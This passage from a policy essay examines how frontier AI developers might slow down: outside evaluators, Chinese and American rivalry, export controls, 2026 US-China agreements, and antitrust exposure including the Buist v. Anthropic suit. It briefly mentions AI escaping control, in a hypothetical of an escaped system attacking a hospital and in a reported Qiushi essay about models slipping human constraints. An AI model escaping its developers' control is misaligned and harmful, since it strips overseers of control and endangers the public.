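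Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry supervise itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, have power only because the law puts them there. Evaluators whom developers invite in could end up like Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Karpf expects evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they assess if they earn far less than the engineers beside them. He would rather the government enforce the law and hold developers liable for the harm they cause.

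The first results support much of this criticism. Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could see, and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can speak to freely. Neither company has to renew its arrangement. But unlike Enron's auditor, METR published a conclusion that led to calls for new regulation. Evaluators like these can warn outsiders that a developer is moving too fast, but they can't make it slow down.

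## Restraint within national blocs and across the US-China divide

The White House accord doesn't bind any Chinese developer, even morally, yet several are close enough behind that they could overtake American developers within months if the Americans paused. Frontier AI development is split mostly between the two countries, each with a limited number of serious developers. Two small groups can act together only if something connects them, such as a court, an inspector or a credible threat. The United States and China have few such connections, and governments control most of them.

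### The Chinese developers

At least six Chinese companies matter: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi also train large models.

None of the six Chinese developers has stayed clearly ahead. DeepSeek became the best known with R1 in January 2025, but a year later Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than DeepSeek's latest model. By the autumn of 2026, Moonshot had the best open-weight model overall and Zhipu the best for cybersecurity. In the basic model of repeated dealing, six equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.83 to keep an agreement, while the three American developers nearest the frontier need at least 0.67. The Chinese group therefore looks harder to restrain by private agreement.

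Members of the Chinese bloc get their money in different ways. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for DeepSeek's research. Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on revenue from shopping, cloud computing and advertising. Moonshot relies on investors, including Alibaba. Zhipu began at Tsinghua University and has taken money from several city government funds, including Hangzhou's and Chengdu's. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so a long delay would cost them more than it would cost Alibaba.

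Most of these companies have commercial reasons to publish their weights. A foreign bank that won't send its data to a Chinese server can still run Kimi on its own machines. Users who run a model themselves also pay for the chips, which helps a developer that is short of them, and Alibaba earns money when customers run its Qwen models on its cloud. The central government also encourages open-source AI. But ByteDance has kept its best models closed, and Alibaba did the same with its largest Qwen model in 2025. An agreement to stop publishing weights would harm most Chinese developers much more than it would harm OpenAI or Anthropic.

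The Chinese state could slow these companies more than it has. Since August 2023, companies offering a chatbot to the public have had to register it and pass a security assessment, which deals largely with political content. Regulators can also act abruptly. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

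China's government could probably stop a training run faster than the US government could. A country-level concentration index, which treats each country as a single firm, is therefore somewhat more accurate for China than for the US. But Chinese officials didn't plan DeepSeek's success, and city governments that invest in a local developer want it to grow. If the central government ordered a halt, the developers would be obeying the state instead of regulating themselves.

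### What Chinese companies have promised

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and the Beijing start-up 01.AI signed later. The twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 included none from these three companies.

Participation in China's domestic scheme is much broader. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the safety commitments of the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell users about their models' limits, and support safety research. The alliance issued an expanded version in July 2025, with more on frontier risks and international cooperation.

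These promises resemble the White House accord more than the Seoul commitments because they set no level of danger at which a company must stop. A research institute under China's industry ministry helps run the alliance, so the promises aren't purely private, and refusing to sign would be close to refusing an official request.

Outsiders know little about whether the signatories comply. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu a D and Alibaba a D-minus. The weaker American developers, Meta and xAI, also received a D. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, rather than any of the six companies, published the closest Chinese equivalent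 to Anthropic's policy, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei's pacing proposal limits how far democracies should slow down alone. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, American companies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could pull ahead if the companies slowed further. Amodei fears that the Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, even if they avoided a disaster, would let China "militarily dominate democracies".

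Estimates of the American lead range from three months to two years. The measured lags of open-weight models are at the lower end, at three to ten months depending on the test. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has ten times China's computing power and converts that into a lead of one to two years.

The shorter figures are for developers that could copy American models, while the longer one is closer to the time China might need if there were nothing new to copy. *America First*, a newsletter essay on pacing, argues on similar grounds, in what it calls speculation, that coordination among American developers would probably slow open models elsewhere too and might preserve the American lead.

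On the shortest estimate of the lead, Amodei's rule allows a delay of three months. He hopes for at least a year, which is possible only if the lead grows or China slows down too, and he asks for both in his essay.

In June 2025, David Sacks estimated that the United States led China in AI by perhaps three to six months and warned that too much regulation could end that lead. Politicians in both parties have made similar arguments. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Lobbyists used the same reasoning to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

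The argument is much stronger against a long pause than against ordinary safety rules. A rule that took up 5 percent of American developers' computing power would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.5-fold. If the tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, and each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, the rule would shorten the lead by 1 to 2.5 weeks. A six-month pause while Chinese developers continued at full speed would use up most or all of the lead on most of the estimates above.

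Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but disputes the value of a lead. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had more robots in its factories. AI-guided drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and an army that can use them. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it launch cyberattacks that the other can't detect or repel.

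By that standard even a five-month lead can be valuable, as it was for the defenders who used Claude Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared. But the advantage was temporary, limited to one field, and far short of military domination.

The value of a lead also affects whether cooperation is possible, because even two parties struggle to keep an agreement when the gain from cheating is very large. If Bauschard is right that a short lead brings no decisive advantage, the United States and China could keep an agreement fairly easily, as long as each could see what the other was doing. If a short lead would be decisive, as Amodei argues, each would be tempted to break the agreement.

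### Would two governments find it easier?

Two governments should be able to bargain more easily than a dozen companies. Five American developers and six Chinese ones form 55 pairs, 30 of them across the divide. If the developers in each country negotiated among themselves and the two governments negotiated with each other, only 26 pairs would need to reach agreement: 10 American, 15 Chinese and the two governments. But this helps only if each government can make its own developers comply. Other conditions for cooperation are weaker across the divide than within either country.

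No court has authority over both the United States and China. If OpenAI and Google signed a lawful contract to share safety tests, either could sue the other in an American court for breaking it. China has no independent courts in the American sense, but the state can punish a developer directly. An agreement between the two governments has neither kind of enforcement, so keeping it must be in each government's own interest, as with the environmental treaties that Barrett studied.

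The two governments deal with each other repeatedly. The November meeting in Shenzhen was the third of the year between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They also have trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so either government could respond to a broken promise on AI in one of those areas. But the relationship depends heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an AI agreement may need to last longer than that.

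Detection is probably the weakest condition. Chinese open-weight releases are easy to check because American researchers can download models such as Kimi and test them. Training is much harder to monitor. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but satellite images of a large data centre don't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a shopping site. Inspectors inside the building could find out more, but each government would worry that they would steal the model or report on the chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Both sides would need those methods before they could safely rely on a promise to slow down.

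Both governments can impose heavy sanctions. The United States and its allies control the best chips and the machines that make them, while China dominates the processing of several minerals that the supply chain needs. Akimitsu finds an HHI of 8,649 for graphite processing and 8,100 for rare-earth processing, with China dominant in both. China's power may not last, because mineral reserves are much less concentrated than refining, and other countries can build refineries. The United States can threaten to withhold chips, but it already withholds its best ones, so it has less left to take away if China breaks an agreement.

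### Why each bloc waits for the other

Even if American developers trust each other, they have a reason not to restrain themselves until Chinese developers do. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all halved their pace, Moonshot could still overtake them. A poorly safeguarded Chinese release could also trigger the competitor clauses in American developers' safety policies, even if those developers had all kept their promises.

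An equal slowdown would keep Chinese developers in second place. Officials in Beijing have even more reason than Sacks to suspect that the leading American developers want rules that protect their position. Chinese officials might accept a limit on a particular dangerous capability more readily than a limit on the rate of progress, because the capability limit would apply to the leader first.

The history of nuclear weapons offers a rough parallel. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its first bomb in 1949. The two countries didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were much closer to equal. This is only one case, but it counts against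 the hope that a large lead will persuade the other side to sign an agreement.

### What export controls do

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it has changed the limits several times. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

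Anthropic has pressed hard for such controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites that paper's estimate that Huawei's chips would provide 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with the companies these controls restrict, so it would benefit commercially from stricter ones.

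The controls have affected the supply of chips much more than the gap in capability. Nvidia has a 25-fold advantage over Huawei, but China's best models are only a few months behind those of the US, partly because Chinese developers don't use only Huawei's chips. According to The Decoder, Anthropic blames the narrow gap on smuggling, computing power rented abroad and distillation. If the new rules stop the smuggling and renting, the gap could grow, though developers could keep using the chips they already have.

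A longer lead would give American companies more time to slow down under Amodei's rule, but it could also make China less willing to slow down with them. Amodei's essay called for global coordination, but it also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility within two days. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators broadly agree that more controls will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

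Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. He thought those chips were probably many years behind. If Chinese buyers are holding back for that reason, the United States might gain little cooperation by offering to sell more H200s. It would probably have to offer better chips, which would shorten the lead that Amodei wants to use.

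Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Bauschard warns of a more serious danger, that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. Controls strict enough to guarantee a long lead could therefore increase the risk of war.

China now faces US export controls whether or not its developers show restraint. The controls would support an agreement better if they depended on China's conduct. The United States could offer to relax some of them in return for inspections, and restore them if China cheated. Neither government has publicly proposed such a deal.

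### What the governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain about the promise of the new channels for consultation, but Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising.

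The clearest results came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both measures in nearly identical words, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would occur "by" November, where Xinhua has "in".

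The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that even at that summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The disagreement continued in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The two sides' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person's involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention this agreement or quote either leader on military AI. It attributes to Xi the statement that AI needs to be kept under human control. Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any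 written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on basic safety limits and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Trump gave no details of the limits, and Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention them.

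| Subject | What the governments have announced | What the announcement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both agreed in writing to exchange views | Any duty to act on them |
| Incident channel | Both agreed in writing to set it up | What counts as an incident, and any duty to report one |
| Military crisis communication | The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | The terms of the memorandum |
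| Humans in military decisions | Bessent described an agreement | A joint text and a way to check compliance |
| "Guardrails" | Trump said the leaders agreed that some were needed | What they would require |

None of these announcements limits the training or release of a model, but the incident channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American developer and attacked a Chinese hospital, American officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. Neither country has to give up a lead to use the channel, which is probably why it was easier to agree on than a slowdown.

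China's leaders may be taking the danger of advanced AI more seriously. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay weakens the claim that Beijing would never consider restraint, but it doesn't commit the government to anything, and Chinese developers continued to release more capable models.

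### Where self-regulation becomes diplomacy

Companies could regulate themselves across the divide in limited ways, such as adopting the same safety tests, publishing comparable frameworks or warning each other about a dangerous flaw. Zhipu, OpenAI and Google all signed the Seoul commitments, so Chinese and American companies can agree on a shared text. But the Frontier Model Forum's members are all American, and since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from using its models. Developers that accuse each other of theft and depend on governments in a technology dispute are unlikely to open their training records to one another.

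A slowdown covering both countries would therefore need governments to negotiate it, verify it and punish violations. Trump and Xi would be making promises about how companies behave, and each would need the power to make those companies comply. Xi could probably order Moonshot or Alibaba to stop. The White House accord gives Trump no comparable power over Anthropic or Meta, so any promise he made about them would depend on their goodwill or on new law. Having fewer parties makes bargaining easier, but only because each government takes over decisions that its companies now make.

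## When restraint among a few rivals counts as collusion

Any agreement among American developers also has to be legal. Antitrust law is strictest with the companies that could most easily agree to restrain themselves, because a few developers that dominate a market can do customers the most harm by holding back together. A wider agreement is more likely to delay a dangerous capability, but it also looks more like a cartel.

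### What the Sherman Act bans

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A company convicted under Section 1 can face a fine of $100 million, and an executive up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for competitors who fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers.

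Private lawsuits can cost more. Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can claim three times their loss, and each company in the agreement is liable for the whole sum. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a slowdown makes a year's subscription worth 5 percent less to them. Together they lose $240 million, so the companies would owe $720 million.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or per se, without asking about their effects. Two bakeries that agree on the price of bread break the law even if the price is fair, and so do two that agree to bake less. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under what they call the rule of reason. It usually has three steps:

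1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

Concentration matters most at the first step, because an agreement among firms with a small market share can't do much harm. In guidelines from 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would normally not challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. A pact to slow AI would be useless at that size, since the firms with the other 80 percent could carry on. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The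 Prompt* (2026).

An agreed limit on the pace of AI development might be illegal per se, since it resembles an agreement among competitors to limit output. But courts usually treat a practice that way only after long experience with it, and they have little experience with agreements to slow a technology for safety reasons. The Justice Department's 1969 case against the car makers, probably the closest precedent, ended in a settlement. A judge might therefore apply the rule of reason, which would give developers a chance to justify the restraint, but they would have difficulty doing so on safety grounds.

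### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its roughly 69,000 members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued. The Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, hasty work that would make bridges and buildings dangerous.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that restricting competitive bidding protected public safety, without asking whether low bids led to unsafe buildings. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so a company couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, and that anyone who wanted one should ask Congress.

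The same reasoning would be a serious problem for a pacing pact. The argument for pacing is that competition pushes developers to move faster than is safe, which is very close to the engineers' argument about price competition. The ruling doesn't depend on the size of the danger, so it wouldn't help a developer to argue that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a collapsed bridge.

Agreements that make competition work better can be lawful under the ruling. If developers adopt a common test for how often a model leaks private data, customers can compare models more easily, which counts in the agreement's favour. An agreement on safeguards against someone using a model to make a pathogen is harder to defend this way, because most of the people it protects aren't customers. Developers can therefore most easily defend agreements on safety work that they already have a commercial reason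 to do.

### Which joint actions carry the most risk

The ranking below is a judgement based on general antitrust principles, and the details of an agreement could move it up or down.

| Joint action | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Very low | Rivals and customers can all use it |
| Exchanging warnings about flaws and attacks | Low | Warnings reveal little about prices or plans |
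| Adopting common tests that anyone may use | Low | Buyers can compare models more easily |
| Setting a minimum standard for release | Medium | The standard could keep small rivals out |
| Telling rivals about unreleased models | High | Each company can match its plans to the others' |
| Refusing to supply developers without a certificate | High | This is a boycott of competitors |
| Agreeing to delay models or limit the pace | Very high | Customers get less than competition would give them |

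Ball is right in principle that even sharing safety information could break the law, but the practical risk looks small if companies are careful about what they share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

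Exchanging details of unreleased models is much riskier, because a company that knows a rival's next model is six months away faces less pressure to compete. Developers could reduce the risk by having an independent auditor tell them only whether each rival's safeguards passed.

Cloud companies or chip makers could become a choke point by setting conditions on the developers they supply, but these conditions also look legally risky if rivals impose them together. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to refuse to serve any developer without a safety certificate, an excluded start-up could sue them for organising a boycott. Each could adopt the same rule independently with much less legal risk.

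A delay is easier to defend when it is a minor part of a real joint project. Suppose four developers shared a laboratory that needed 30 days to test each model. An agreement to wait for the results would be easier to defend in court than an agreement simply to release nothing for 30 days, though the companies would have to show that the wait was necessary.

### Slowing down without an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so Anthropic can lawfully slow down by itself, even if it expects OpenAI to notice and do the same. American law generally tolerates such parallel behaviour, but groups of four in the laboratory experiments rarely managed it without talking.

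Developers could face antitrust action for bargaining in public. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, one of only two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, alleging that its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite the other publisher to end a price war. The FTC Act, unlike section 1 of the Sherman Act, covers an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. A chief executive who announced "we will halve our pace if our three main rivals do" would be taking a similar risk.

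### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists limits on "technical development" among the agreements it prohibits, so it covers an agreement to slow AI development more explicitly than the Sherman Act does. But it exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. Developers could try to argue that the safety benefits of their agreement meet that test.

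A 2021 case shows how the European Commission might approach a pact among developers. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid, so it drew roughly the same distinction between shared standards and shared limits. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's competition chief is unlikely to favour a private slowdown, but it also reports the chief's concerns about the need to regulate AI companies.

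### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published the pacing proposal, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the complaint calls SpaceXAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

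*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit in which the plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The suit therefore challenges self-regulation itself, as well as the alleged harm to subscribers.

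The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and *Professional Engineers* makes such a claim unnecessary.

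A public agreement can be as illegal as a secret one, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that it existed. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion and doesn't commit xAI to any particular pace. The work Lehane mentioned could have concerned testing standards, which are much easier to defend. Proving a loss may be harder still. The lack of any visible slowdown supports critics who doubt the companies' sincerity, but it would help the companies in court.

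For developers, the most awkward part of the case is its use of Amodei's request for legal permission. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and the complaint presents this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. Because the Constitution protects petitions to the government, companies can generally ask together for an exemption without breaking antitrust law, but a court may still let plaintiffs use the request as evidence. If plaintiffs succeeded in using it this way, cautious companies might become less willing to ask whether a safety project is legal.

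By early December, the press had reported no ruling in the case.

### The companies ask for an exemption

Amodei wanted the government to mediate conversations between developers "or at least enable" them. AI companies later seem to have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The "moat" in the title is business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out.

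Unlike Amodei, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The complaint in *Buist* presents this as proof of intent. But Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in AI's safety, and a company can do much of that work by itself or through outside testing. He didn't say in this statement that OpenAI would join an agreement on the pace of development without legal protection.

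The request had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let companies this powerful collaborate under an exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

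### Would an exemption entrench the leaders?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that can legally agree on the pace of development can also agree on a pace that suits them. They could set a standard that their own models already meet, or require audits that only large companies can afford. An audit that costs $10 million a year is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $50 million. Executives who meet every month to discuss release dates could also easily drift into discussing prices.

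An agreement among the leading developers to restrain themselves shields them from new competitors only when it also restrains outsiders, for example because cloud companies or the government enforce it against them. The leaders have both safety and commercial reasons to want such rules. These motives may be impossible to separate, so lawmakers would do better to look at who writes the rules and whether a newcomer can meet them.

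The opposite worry is that fear of lawsuits deters useful safety work. A company's lawyers might advise against an exchange that a court would probably allow, because even if the company won, it might spend years defending the case and have to hand over internal documents. Outsiders cannot count the projects that lawyers stopped, so the harm is easy to underestimate.

The visible evidence suggests the law hasn't prevented the safer kinds of cooperation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats in 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept planning their standards body after the *Buist* suit. The law appears mainly to deter agreements on the pace of development, which also pose the greatest danger to competition.

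### Four ways to give developers permission

| Option | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Yes, within its terms | Congress could make it too broad |
| Justice Department business review letter | No | It doesn't bind courts |
| Standards body | No, though the body itself may owe less | Large members can capture it |
| Government-led rules | Largely, where the law requires the conduct | The government has to want them |

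A statutory antitrust exemption can be narrow. After the antitrust case that helped end the Television Code, broadcasters worried that even meeting to discuss television violence might be illegal. In 1990 Congress gave them three years to develop voluntary guidelines on violence without antitrust liability, but excluded boycotts from the exemption. ABC, CBS and NBC published joint guidelines after two years. The industry's critics were not satisfied, and in 1996 Congress required new televisions to include a chip that lets parents block violent programmes. AI developers could get a similar exemption for testing and incident reports, with an expiry date and public minutes. An exemption for limits on the pace of development would need much closer supervision.

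A business review letter is quicker to get. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The Department can later change its position, and the letter doesn't prevent subscribers or a state attorney general from suing. A letter is therefore useful for a testing programme that is probably legal already, but a weak basis for a slowdown. Law360 reports that a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, so the Department might at least consider a request.

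A standards body can set tests under existing law if its process is fair and open. Under a 2004 law, a body that notifies the government of its work can limit its antitrust liability to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but its member companies don't get this protection. Companies can also capture a standards body. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in buildings, and they won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court held that the private standard-setting process didn't shield them from antitrust law.

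Government-led rules mostly avoid the antitrust problem, because a developer that obeys a legal limit hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. Informal government encouragement doesn't avoid it. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and approved of their buying programme, so the White House accord wouldn't protect a private agreement on the pace of development. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI would require a willing administration, and the current one has called the companies' request moat-digging.

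Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November 2026 opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help, though at least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents selected answers without a count, and the Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so it is a weak measure of opinion in the field. The experts' reasons are more informative. One feared that Congress would write rules that new technology soon made obsolete, and noted that agencies can withdraw guidance more easily. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

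One contributor doubted that the agencies could weigh greater safety against lost competition, because *Professional Engineers* might rule it out. If it does, guidance could reassure developers about shared tests and warnings, but it couldn't legalize an agreement to limit the pace of development. Another contributor opposed an exemption and wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance instead. Developers could then all slow down at once without colluding, but the government would make that decision for them.
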